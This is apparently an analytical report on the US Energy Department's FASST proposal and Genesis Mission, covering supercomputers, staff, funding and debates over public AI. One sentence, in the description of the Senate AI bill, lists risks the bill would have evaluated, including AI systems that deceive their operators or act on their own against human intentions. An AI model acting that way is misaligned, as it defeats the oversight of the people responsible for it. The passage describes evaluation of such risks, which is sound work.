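# Critiques and assessments of the US Energy Department's bid to lead public AI capability

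## What the Energy Department proposed and what leading in AI could mean

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds physical science, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and owns 17 national laboratories, including Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Contractors run most of the laboratories. Since 2024 DOE has also tried to become the government's main builder of artificial intelligence. Its first attempt was a proposal called FASST, which Congress never funded. The second is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Think tanks, former officials and researchers disagree about whether the department is capable of leading in AI, partly because they differ on what that role should involve.

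Two parts of DOE matter most here. The Office of Science funds basic research and supercomputers that outside scientists may use, with a budget of a little over $8 billion a year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so NNSA relies heavily on simulation to judge whether the weapons still work, and it owns some of the world's largest computers for this purpose.

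### FASST

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) in May 2024 and followed with a roadmap in July. The department's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the aim as building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The plan had four parts, each of which depended on the one before. Staff would turn the output of decades of experiments and simulations into training data. DOE would build new supercomputers for AI, the laboratories would use them to train large models, and scientists would adapt those models to particular problems, such as finding battery materials or running the power grid.

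In a May 2024 talk, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, sketched two base models, one for open science and one for national security. Both would learn from general text and code as well as scientific data. Teams would then produce about ten specialised models a year, in fields from particle physics to carbon storage. He wanted 1,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or measurements) of training data over five years. By his figures, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had each trained on about 15 trillion.

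The computing target was just as ambitious, at 1,000 "AI exaflops" by fiscal year 2030. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. At full speed, machines of that size would take about a day to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report a training run. Stevens also asked for the equivalent of 2,000 full-time staff and warned that data preparation could delay everything else.

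Stevens argued that DOE should lead in AI because its missions need the best scientific tools available, AI is becoming one of them, and companies left to themselves will not meet the department's scientific and security needs. He also argued that anyone who regulates AI will need expertise from outside the regulated industry, which DOE could supply as a "trusted neutral party". He thought the government had focused too much on reducing AI's risks and too little on building its own non-commercial systems.

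The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* would have written the programme into law and authorised $2.4 billion a year for it over five years. The bill would have required DOE to set up at least eight AI centres at the laboratories, hire and train at least 500 new researchers, and develop "best-in-class" foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) within three years. It also included a programme to evaluate AI risks. These included AI systems that can generate classified information, help with nuclear weapons information or with chemical and biological threats, deceive their operators, or act on their own against human intentions.

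The bill would only have permitted spending, because Congress appropriates money separately. Congress neither passed the bill nor appropriated the money. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 10 July 2024 and marks it defunct. The White House had asked for $455 million for FASST in its 2025 budget. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked on government systems and in the AI industry, wrote in his notes on FASST that it still had no funding that November, and later added that Genesis had replaced it.

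### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), dated 24 November, likens the new effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Secretary of Energy to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform is meant to connect DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud services with scientific datasets, simulation tools, foundation models for particular sciences, and AI agents that can plan and run research tasks. It would also include robotic laboratories, so that machines can carry out experiments that AI systems propose. DOE hopes to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

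The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national science and technology challenges, 90 days to identify the available computing, and 120 days to choose the first data and models. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the secretary was to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge. This deadline was soft, because the secretary had only to attempt a demonstration on a single problem, and only as far as existing appropriations allowed.

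The Department of Energy (DOE) published 26 challenges, more than the minimum. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* ranges from fusion power and microchips to radioactive waste cleanup and building operations, and each entry includes a short argument that DOE is the right body to take on the problem.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that an executive order cannot create money or legal authority. They describe the near-term tasks as mainly coordination and planning. Only DOE receives specific instructions, so other agencies' participation is more of a hope for now. Sokhansanj and Arnold do identify one suitable source of funding, the $150 million that Congress gave DOE earlier in 2025 for work on "transformational artificial intelligence models", which is available through September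 2026.

The programme has since grown. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs it and now describes its goal as an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). It had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

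That October announcement also uses a new term that can mislead. DOE now often writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where others write AI. Elsewhere, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. DOE's documents use the term much more loosely, and it is best read there as "AI for science". The announced projects include a digital replica of a fusion device and software for designing radiation-proof chips, and Gil says the winning teams have already shown what SI can do.

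### Three meanings of "leading"

A claim that DOE should lead in AI could mean at least three things. The distinction between these meanings is this report's own; DOE's documents tend not to separate them.

- DOE could train general-purpose models that match the best from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.
- It could build models, datasets and shared computers for science.
- It could keep public experts, independent of the companies, who are able to test and oversee AI.

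These ambitions need different resources. A laboratory can do excellent AI-assisted chemistry with a general model that somebody else trained. A tester needs access to a company's model and people who know what to look for, but may not need a giant computer. So evidence that DOE cannot outspend OpenAI would count heavily against the general-purpose ambition and much less against the ambitions in science and testing.

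Both programmes promise AI for science, but neither promises outright to match the companies' general-purpose models. The Senate bill came closest, since it defined "frontier AI" to include models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and asked DOE to develop the underlying science. But the "best-in-class" models it called for were to serve open science and national security. Stevens set enormous targets, but he also had DOE's missions in mind, and he advised the laboratories to start building applications on openly available models and swap in better ones later.

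The Genesis order has still less in it about general-purpose models. Trump wrote of a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, but the models he ordered are "domain-specific". In practice DOE has turned to companies for the general-purpose part. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), would be the AI model provider at the national laboratories. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched its own series of open-weight models for science as a "shared public asset". Arcee AI leads development of the first, and DOE scientists supply reviewed scientific material, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The laboratories' share of the model-building looks smaller now than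 it did two years earlier, when Stevens held up AuroraGPT, Argonne's own model project, as an example of the organisation that one foundation model takes. AuroraGPT had eight working groups, for everything from data to distribution.

The two programmes differ most over independent expertise, which was an explicit aim of FASST. The roadmap promised insight into "properties of AI systems at scale", Stevens proposed DOE as the neutral party, and the Senate bill included a risk programme. The Genesis order contains nothing about testing companies' models. Its security provisions cover DOE's own platform, including who may use it and how to protect the data. Sokhansanj and Arnold think Genesis gives the government a chance to build the capacity to understand and govern AI-driven science. That is reasonable, but the order does not require DOE to build it. Members of Congress have proposed separate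 bills on evaluation.

### The supporters' case

Supporters first point to DOE's data. Stevens called the department the world's largest producer of scientific data, classified and unclassified, and the Senate bill described its holdings as "unrivaled". Some of DOE's own examples are persuasive. For instance, it has more than 30 years of operating records from plants that process radioactive waste, and no AI company has comparable records. But Stevens also said that most of the department's data is not yet in a form that a model can use.

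DOE's instruments may be harder to copy than its data. The department runs 34 user facilities, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources, where visiting scientists run experiments. It also has test reactors and a genome institute. A model that suggests a new material is of limited use until someone makes and measures it, and DOE can do both. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, lists datasets, instruments and laboratory talent as the department's strengths.

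The usual figure for DOE's talent is 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers across the laboratories. Most of them are experts in something other than training large models, and the Senate bill's 500 recruits and Stevens's 2,000 staff suggest that the programme's own backers did not think the existing workforce was enough. The figure is better evidence that DOE has people who can use scientific AI and notice when it is wrong.

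DOE also has long experience with the kind of computing AI requires. In 2012, Oak Ridge built its Titan supercomputer around GPUs, the processors now used to train most large AI models. The department's later exascale machines, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, also use GPUs, and more supercomputers are on the way.

Classified work is probably the one item on the list for which the country has no substitute. NNSA holds weapons data that cannot leave secure facilities, so any model that learns from it has to run inside them. Testing whether a chatbot gives away something dangerous about bomb design also requires knowing which details are dangerous, and few people outside NNSA and its laboratories are allowed to know that.

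Together, these assets make a good case for DOE's role in science and in some kinds of testing, but a much weaker case for a general-purpose model. Fusion measurements would not obviously improve a general-purpose assistant, and the companies also have GPUs.

### The argument for public ownership

Some people want the government to build general-purpose AI for reasons largely unrelated to DOE's particular strengths. Ganesh Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, and Alex Pascal spent seven years at the White House. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), they call for AI that the public funds, owns and runs, from data centres to finished models, alongside private industry. They would also regulate AI companies somewhat like railways or telephone networks.

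Sitaraman and Pascal worry mainly that the government will depend on a few firms for all its AI. It can then end up paying whatever they charge, and a firm might withhold its product over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. A public alternative would help even if only the government used it, because officials could better judge companies' offers and do the work in-house when those offers were poor. Sitaraman and Pascal also expect companies to neglect work that earns no return, including AI safety research.

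They go further than Stevens on safety. They argue that to do cutting-edge research, the government needs its own capabilities, with which public employees and independent researchers can "build frontier models and conduct safety testing". If a dangerous new ability appears, they would prefer that accountable officials encounter it first, in a classified facility. This makes independent oversight depend on the government having its own general-purpose model. That is a large claim, and they do not explain why access to the companies' models would not be enough. By their standard, FASST was a step in the right direction but too small and too reliant on private infrastructure.

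Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, dismisses all of this. He thinks the worst mistake is to assume the government can simply buy expert staff, when industry offers them more. He also objects that DOE has never worked the way the paper recommends. A contractor runs Oak Ridge, and firms such as IBM and HPE have built the supercomputers, an arrangement that in his view has succeeded for decades. *The government has no business in AI*, from the free-market think tank CEI, argues more bluntly that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished".

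Lockwood is right about DOE's history, which weakens the complaint that FASST leaned on private firms, but the worry about dependence remains. A laboratory controls a supercomputer once IBM has delivered it, whereas a company that hosts a model can switch it off. The choice of open-weight models for Genesis helps, since a laboratory can keep running a copy whatever the developer later decides. Sitaraman and Pascal would presumably still want the government to be able to train the next model.

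In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders (2026) made a more drastic version of the argument in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. A takeover would get around Lockwood's objection about hiring, at least for as long as the staff chose to stay. Neither FASST nor the Genesis order proposes anything close to this.

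## Whether the department has the computers and staff to rival frontier companies

By the usual measure, DOE's supercomputers are among the best in the world. The Top500 list ranks machines twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of equations. Only five systems on the November 2026 list exceeded one exaflop, and three of them (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) belong to DOE, according to a Chinese news article by 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. But the list is little help in comparing DOE with OpenAI or Google, because the big AI and cloud companies never really started submitting their machines (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*).

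Darío Gil, who directs DOE's Genesis Mission, called in June for "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement the department's simulation machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*.

### The new machines

DOE has announced three such computers, each in partnership with companies.

| Machine | Laboratory | GPUs | Partners | Status, early December 2026 |
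|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Oracle, NVIDIA | Installation began by mid-2026; probably not yet in full service |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA, probably Vera Rubin | Oracle, NVIDIA | Planned |

Lux arrived late. Oak Ridge first promised it for early 2026, but it was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. In November, Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported that it was live, the first Genesis machine to get that far. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox in the first half of 2026, and an article from those months, NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, described it as "being stood up now". If Lux was the first to go live, Equinox probably missed its date too.

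Sources disagree about which chip Solstice will use. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* specified Blackwell in October 2025, as did NVIDIA, but NVIDIA later said the machine would use Vera Rubin, the next generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gave 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice together, which works out at 20 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per chip. Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing business, later put Solstice alone at 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip. A switch to a newer chip would explain the higher per-chip figure, so Solstice will probably use Vera Rubin.

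### What "5,000 exaflops" means

El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the Top500, scored 1.8 exaflops. The figure given for Solstice is almost 3,000 times higher, but it is for a different kind of arithmetic, so the two can't be compared directly.

The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Physical simulations often need that much precision, since a small rounding error can grow over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precision. Companies now train models largely with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and often run the finished models with 4-bit ones, which can take only 16 different values. A chip can do far more of these low-precision operations per second than 64-bit ones.

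Lux's rated speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it uses. OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre that operates the machine, rates it at 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and 0.317 with 64-bit numbers. The 4-bit rating is about 126 times the 64-bit rating. On the Top500 test, Lux reached 0.22 exaflops and ranked 14th.

Buck's figure of 5,000 exaflops is almost certainly for 4-bit arithmetic. He also said that it was five times the entire Top500 combined, but it is about 250 times the list's official total of 19.57 exaflops. Presumably he was counting the other machines' low-precision speed as well. That would be a fairer comparison, but it would mean that neither the 5,000 exaflops nor the fivefold ratio can be compared with the published rankings.

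### A training run on DOE's machines

The time these computers would take to train a large model is a better measure. It can be estimated for a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The estimate assumes that each Blackwell chip can do 5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, OLCF's rating for the comparable AMD chips in Lux. It also assumes that the run achieves 30% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

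Equinox would then perform 10,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10^19 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations would take 6.7 million seconds, or about 77 days. Solstice would need about 8 days with the same chips, and perhaps 3 with Vera Rubin. Lux would need more than six months. These times would double if the run used 16-bit numbers, and would fall by a quarter if utilisation reached 40%.

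DOE compares better with frontier companies on computing than on spending. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. So Equinox, the smaller of the two Argonne machines, could in principle do the final training run of such a model in under three months.

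However, the final training run uses only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Developers run many smaller experiments to decide what to train, and some large runs fail. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for the research that finds them. The companies keep many of those methods secret. If DOE trained a model with 10^26 operations using published methods, it would probably be weaker than one Anthropic trained with the same number of operations.

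DOE would also need chips to run a finished model. It would not have to serve hundreds of millions of customers, but thousands of scientists using AI agents could still require a lot of hardware.

The machines also have other users. Half of Lux's time goes to paying users, so a training run confined to the Genesis half would take more than a year. Equinox has to support the Genesis challenges, including a plan to train models on nuclear cleanup operations. A single 77-day run would shut out everyone else for a fifth of the year, which would be hard to defend to the scientists DOE bought the machine for.

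The companies have far more computing power than the department. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that the world's installed AI chips equal more than 15 million H100s (NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023), as 翁 reports. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of that total in late 2025, an average of about 14% each. If each chip in the department's Lux and Equinox machines counts as two and a half H100s, the two together equal about 35,000 H100s, or about a quarter of one percent of the world total.

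Solstice would make a real difference, adding between 2% and 4% of today's total on the same basis, depending on the chip. But the total is growing fast, and the capacity companies install each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. NVIDIA called Solstice's 100,000 GPUs "record-breaking" when it announced the machine. Thirteen months later, Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, described company clusters above that size as outgrowing single data centres. These shares also leave out DOE's older exascale machines, which have tens of thousands of GPUs but are also needed for a great deal of simulation.

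### Second in line

Money is one obstacle to getting chips. Another, Lockwood argues, is that scientific computing centres are "second in line" behind the AI companies. By November 2025, NVIDIA had been shipping its Blackwell chip in volume for most of a year, but the chip was only starting to appear on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The few examples he found were in servers of eight GPUs, while cloud companies were filling data centres with racks of 72. Lockwood thinks this was because scientists could not get the chip, though one of the list's organisers suggested that they were uneasy about it.

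The list a year later fits his account. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in 33 years, while AI data centres took up new hardware. This is indirect evidence, since some supercomputing centres may have lacked money or been waiting for a later chip. Getting hardware after AI companies also has one advantage for DOE. Government laboratories used to debug new hardware for industry, but Lockwood notes that Doudna, DOE's next machine at Berkeley, will use a rack that Dell designed for AI companies, and those companies should have found most of its faults by then.

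Lockwood worries more about the terms on which DOE gets its AI computers. The department normally spends years on a competitive purchase. The process that produced Discovery, which Oak Ridge expects in 2028, became public in 2023. Equinox and Solstice did not go through such a process. Lockwood linked them to DOE's invitation to companies to build AI data centres on laboratory land, including sites with room for a gigawatt of power at Argonne and 800 megawatts at Oak Ridge.

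He suggested that a company such as Oracle might build a commercial data centre on this land and let Genesis use part of it. A laboratory that once spent about $100 million a year on its own supercomputer might instead spend that money on power, space and cooling for a cloud provider, and so be both the provider's landlord and its customer. He expected this to spread costs around without lowering them, and he feared that the budget for scientific supercomputers would gradually become a budget for commercial ones.

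Lockwood calls this "all speculation" and says he may be "wildly wrong". He based it on conversations at a conference and on his time at Microsoft, where he tried to arrange similar partnerships. He admits to some resentment that a rival cloud company got the deal. He now works for VAST Data, which sells storage systems, and says the job biased what he paid attention to at the conference.

Lux has turned out differently, because the laboratory has become the cloud provider and still controls the machine. The first announcement said Lux would use Oracle's cloud, but Lockwood wrote in a later note that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026 and that, as he understands it, AMD will buy time on the machine. OLCF confirms much of this. It operates Lux for DOE, AMD shares the investment, and AMD and other paying partners use the half that Genesis does not. Outside companies can rent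 time for between six months and five years.

The landlord arrangement remains possible at Argonne, where the Department of Energy (DOE)'s March 2026 timeline still listed Oracle's cloud business as a partner in both machines. DOE also said in 2025 that Oracle would give it immediate access to other AI computers, so DOE is already a cloud customer to some extent.

### Staff

Even with rented computers, the department needs people who know how to train large models on them. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that these skills are scarce in the federal workforce and that industry pays very well for them. Limited salaries, federal hiring restrictions and political uncertainty make recruitment harder. In the near term, Genesis will depend on the people DOE already has, and CSIS thinks budget cuts and departures have strained that workforce.

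The argument is plausible, but CSIS gives no figures for pay or staff losses, so it is hard to tell whether DOE is short of a few specialists or of whole teams. CSIS also doesn't distinguish between DOE's own employees, who are subject to federal pay scales and hiring freezes, and laboratory staff, most of whom work for contractors. Contractors have more freedom over salaries, although DOE's budget still has to cover them. That freedom may help a laboratory keep a good physicist who knows some machine learning, but it is unlikely to be enough for someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI also wants to hire.

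DOE's main answer so far is to train people. In October it announced a fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, who will study both AI and a scientific field and spend time at a national laboratory and at a company. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) puts the cost at up to $100 million, with $20 million for fiscal year 2027 and the rest dependent on Congress. The programme takes four years, so the first fellows will probably finish around 2031, and some may then choose to work for a company instead of a national laboratory.

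For comparison, Rick Stevens asked for the equivalent of 2,000 full-time staff for FASST. The fellowship could be a sensible way to train scientists to use AI well, but it is far too small and slow to give DOE a team that could compete with a frontier company.

Partner companies can fill part of the gap. DOE expects members of its Genesis consortium to contribute resources such as technical expertise and computing, and AMD has offered to help Lux's users use the machine effectively. Such partnerships are probably the quickest way to get specialists into the laboratories, but they do less for DOE's independence because the specialists still work for the companies and can leave when the partnership ends.

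### What DOE's models have added

Gil named creating "scientifically-tailored frontier models" among the most important measures of Genesis's success. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, whose laboratory teams build shared software for the scientists working on the challenges, is partly responsible for this work. Some of its teams handle model evaluation, AI agents and safety. Another, the "Data Detectives", has to find out what data DOE has and where it is, which suggests that the problem Stevens warned about in 2024 remains unsolved.

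By March 2026 the department had listed ten early projects as under way. They include Fusion-FM, a foundation model for magnetic fusion; SYNAPS-I, for images from X-ray and neutron sources; and GRID-UNI, a set of AI agents for the power grid. These are good uses of the department's data and instruments, but the list is not evidence that the models work.

Some of the more specific claims come from DOE's suppliers. AMD says that researchers using Frontier cut the time for a plant-imaging analysis from 168 hours to less than a minute. That would be an enormous gain in speed, but a faster analysis may or may not lead to a discovery. Buck described a model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 about fusion, so that DOE researchers could ask it questions, but NVIDIA built the model.

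The small projects that Genesis funds may provide better evidence than a supplier's best example, especially if DOE publishes the failures. DOE requires each team to measure whether AI gives its research a real advantage. After six months, or nine with an extension, officials decide whether the team may compete for a larger award.

IFP doubts that DOE should try to lead in computing on its own. Companies have put more than $100 billion into new data centres, a sum the government cannot match. IFP suggests that the department might do better as a "coordinating and derisking body" that brings companies' computers and experts to publicly funded scientists and takes on early work that investors would avoid.

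The history of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports this view. DOE's Brookhaven laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, and DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on it. DOE made an essential contribution without having to build the model. The example is less reassuring to those who worry about depending on companies, such as Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal.

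IFP is open to DOE continuing to build some models. It accepts that general-purpose chatbots will not be enough for the Genesis challenges, many of which will need specialised models. But industry has led in scientific AI so far, so IFP wants DOE to ask what each new model would add. It gives three possible answers: DOE could release the model openly, scientists could learn modern AI methods by building it, or the model could draw on knowledge that only the laboratories have.

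Genesis-Science-1, the open-weight model that Arcee AI is developing with material from DOE scientists, does well on the first and last of these conditions. It probably does less to teach those scientists how to train a model, because Arcee leads that work. If a laboratory used its own records to train a fusion or nuclear-cleanup model, that model could meet all three conditions and would need far less computing than a rival to Claude.

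Coordination would not solve the staffing problem either. IFP says DOE will need strong programme managers to run work that spans laboratories, and full-time staff who understand the many kinds of legal agreement it can make with companies. These people may be easier to hire than AI researchers, but the department will need them before it signs the agreements.

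## Whether the money, focus and speed match the Genesis Mission's goals

Genesis began without its own budget. A year later, other agencies and companies had pledged more than $7.5 billion, but its director, Darío Gil, still called it "limited by funding" in Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Genesis can be short of money despite these pledges because DOE controls little of the total.

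| Money | Amount | Where it comes from | New money for DOE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation law, July 2025 | $265 million | Congress | Yes, but it predates Genesis |
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly DOE's existing budget | Partly |
| Call for projects, March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly DOE's existing budget | Partly at most |
| Pledges from about 15 agencies | Over $5 billion | Their own budgets | No |
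| Pledges from companies | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access, usage credits and the like | Yes, but much of it is not cash |
| Request for an AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Funds for hydrogen projects | Both chambers rejected it |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Annual appropriations | Undecided |

The rows overlap, since some of the reconciliation money went into the awards.

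### Old money and new

The December package included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a shared system for models and data, and $30 million for the consortium that builds Genesis's scientific models. But Lockwood points out that it also included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego. He concludes that DOE "recolored" money it already had. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, describes a mixture of new and planned work, and says DOE first opened some of the awards in 2024.

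As Lockwood understands it, DOE funded the March call from its programme offices' research budgets and is making those offices compete to win the money back. DOE has confirmed part of this. Stephenson (2026) told physicists in *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* that the awards would use "prior and current fiscal year funds" and that six DOE offices were taking part. So Congress had already approved the money, but it's unclear from this how the offices would otherwise have spent it.

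IFP traces most of the money in both packages to DOE's regular appropriations and the laboratories' discretionary research funds. Some came from the reconciliation law, a large budget act that gave NNSA $115 million for AI on top of the $150 million for DOE's civilian work. Even if all $265 million had gone into the two packages, it would have covered only 43% of their total. Lockwood is mostly right, although the reconciliation money was a real increase. The reliance on existing money was predictable, since CSIS had read the original order as a plan to redeploy resources.

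The outside pledges are larger but harder to value. In July the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Congress had not passed the 2027 budget at the time, and the department will presumably spend most of the money on its own problems.

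Companies' contributions rose from over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November. Google's share included $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. A company sets the price of its own tokens, so a pledge like this may cost it much less than the stated value. Free computing still helps scientists who would otherwise have to pay for it, but DOE can't use it to pay programme managers' salaries.

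### What Congress has offered

The $1.2 billion request was for a new Office of AI and Quantum, mainly to support the three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, along with some quantum computing. It would not have raised federal spending by that amount. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the administration wanted to repurpose money Congress had already provided for hydrogen hubs.

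After both chambers turned this down, the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft in November that would cap spending on Genesis work across three DOE offices at roughly $467.8 million. That is about a fifth of the $2.4 billion a year that the Senate bill would have authorised for FASST, and a cap does not necessarily provide extra money. Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission when Wilkinson reported on 23 November. A stopgap law keeps DOE at 2026 funding levels until midnight on 11 December.

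Gil says he has "no bigger priority" than Congress. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said that Genesis needs more appropriations for science and a bipartisan law establishing the mission if it is to last. FASST received neither the additional appropriations nor a law.

### Whether other research is paying

If Genesis mostly uses money that DOE already had, other work has probably lost funding. CSIS expected research programmes to lose funds and some scientists to lose computer time.

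In March 2026 DOE announced that it would merge its nuclear and particle physics programmes. All the physicists interviewed for Cho's *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026), a report in *Science*, expected DOE to squeeze their programmes to help pay for Genesis. Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago gave a more practical reason for the merger, saying the department had lost too many staff to keep its old structure. In late 2025, when DOE created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum, Cho had reported a broader worry among observers that the Office of Science might shrink and keep only the research that nobody else wanted. By April 2026, DOE had announced no plans to move the office's programmes.

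The 2027 budget request is better evidence than the merger. The Department of Energy asked for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than in 2026, and named Genesis as a primary focus. Zhang reports proposed cuts of 54% to biological and environmental research, 20% to basic energy sciences (largely materials and chemistry), 9% each to particle and nuclear physics, and only 1% to advanced computing.

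The 9% figure understates what nuclear physicists would lose. Running accelerators and building new ones takes up more than three-quarters of their programme's budget. By Stephenson's figures, the total would fall from $866 million to $791 million, but research would lose $62 million, or about 30% of its current funding.

Still, Genesis is a poor explanation for most of these cuts. The White House had asked for a 14% cut to the Office of Science a year earlier, before Genesis existed, but Congress kept the budget at about $8.2 billion. The administration says the environmental cuts are meant to end spending on climate change. Physics was also short of money before Genesis. Rameika and Mantica (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101*, told DOE's science advisers in March that particle physics had been close to the lower of its planned budgets "for the last couple of years".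 The closure of Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider in February is also weak evidence that DOE diverted money to Genesis, since DOE is reusing parts of the collider for the next one on the same site.

In his November interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The history of the budget requests supports him on the proposed cuts, but his denial is harder to accept for the March call, which DOE said it would pay for from existing funds.

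Physicists can win some of that money back. Two of the 26 challenges concern fundamental physics and particle accelerators, and particle physicists also contribute to three others, on quantum technology and microelectronics. But a physicist who wanted to run an ordinary experiment now has to propose an AI project, often with a company. Even if the money stays in physics, it will pay for different research. Judging how much money has moved would require knowing how much each office paid into the call and how much its researchers received.

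Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, is more worried about funding outside DOE. He told Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that the Genesis awards were good, but that the president had also proposed a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science. The cut would reduce NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a loss 16 times the size of the March call.

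Ramzanali argues that the two agencies do different jobs. NSF paid for decades of the research behind today's AI, and he expects future advances to come partly from mathematicians, biologists and cognitive scientists. An NSF representative replied that NSF's work and DOE's are complementary. That is close to Ramzanali's own point and does little to answer his worry. But the cut is only a proposal, and Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026.

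### Twenty-six challenges

IFP supports Genesis but thinks DOE is attempting too much at once. It notes that the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares Genesis, "had one goal, not 26". Most of the Genesis challenges grew out of existing laboratory projects. The March call added to the confusion by listing 21 topics that only partly match the 26 challenges.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair. A department that funds many sciences will always have many aims, and the administration, not the scientists, chose the analogy. IFP argues more persuasively that the challenges and the platform compete for the same effort. A model for nuclear cleanup needs Savannah River's records and specialists, plus time on one supercomputer. A general platform for materials science would have to combine data, computers and robotic laboratories from several sites. DOE could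 do either well and still make little progress on the other, so IFP wants it to choose which comes first.

The number of challenges also matters because the awards are small. The first 278 projects share roughly $300 million, an average of less than $12 million per challenge. According to AIP, one project on AI and nuclear energy gets $60 million over three years, a fifth of the total, which leaves an average of less than $900,000 for each of the other 277. Many of these are short trials, for which a small grant may be enough, but they are unlikely to transform a field.

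Nuclear energy is also one of the few challenges with clear numerical targets. DOE wants AI to make reactor schedules twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. IFP asks for similar targets for other challenges, such as how much cheaper electricity or nuclear cleanup should become. Without them, Congress will find it hard to tell whether a finished project has succeeded.

IFP also explains why DOE may not want to narrow its list of challenges. Each laboratory specialises in different work, so dropping a challenge can hurt one laboratory and help another. Members of Congress may then oppose a programme that brings nothing to their state. IFP proposes protecting existing grants and letting every laboratory compete for the remaining priorities.

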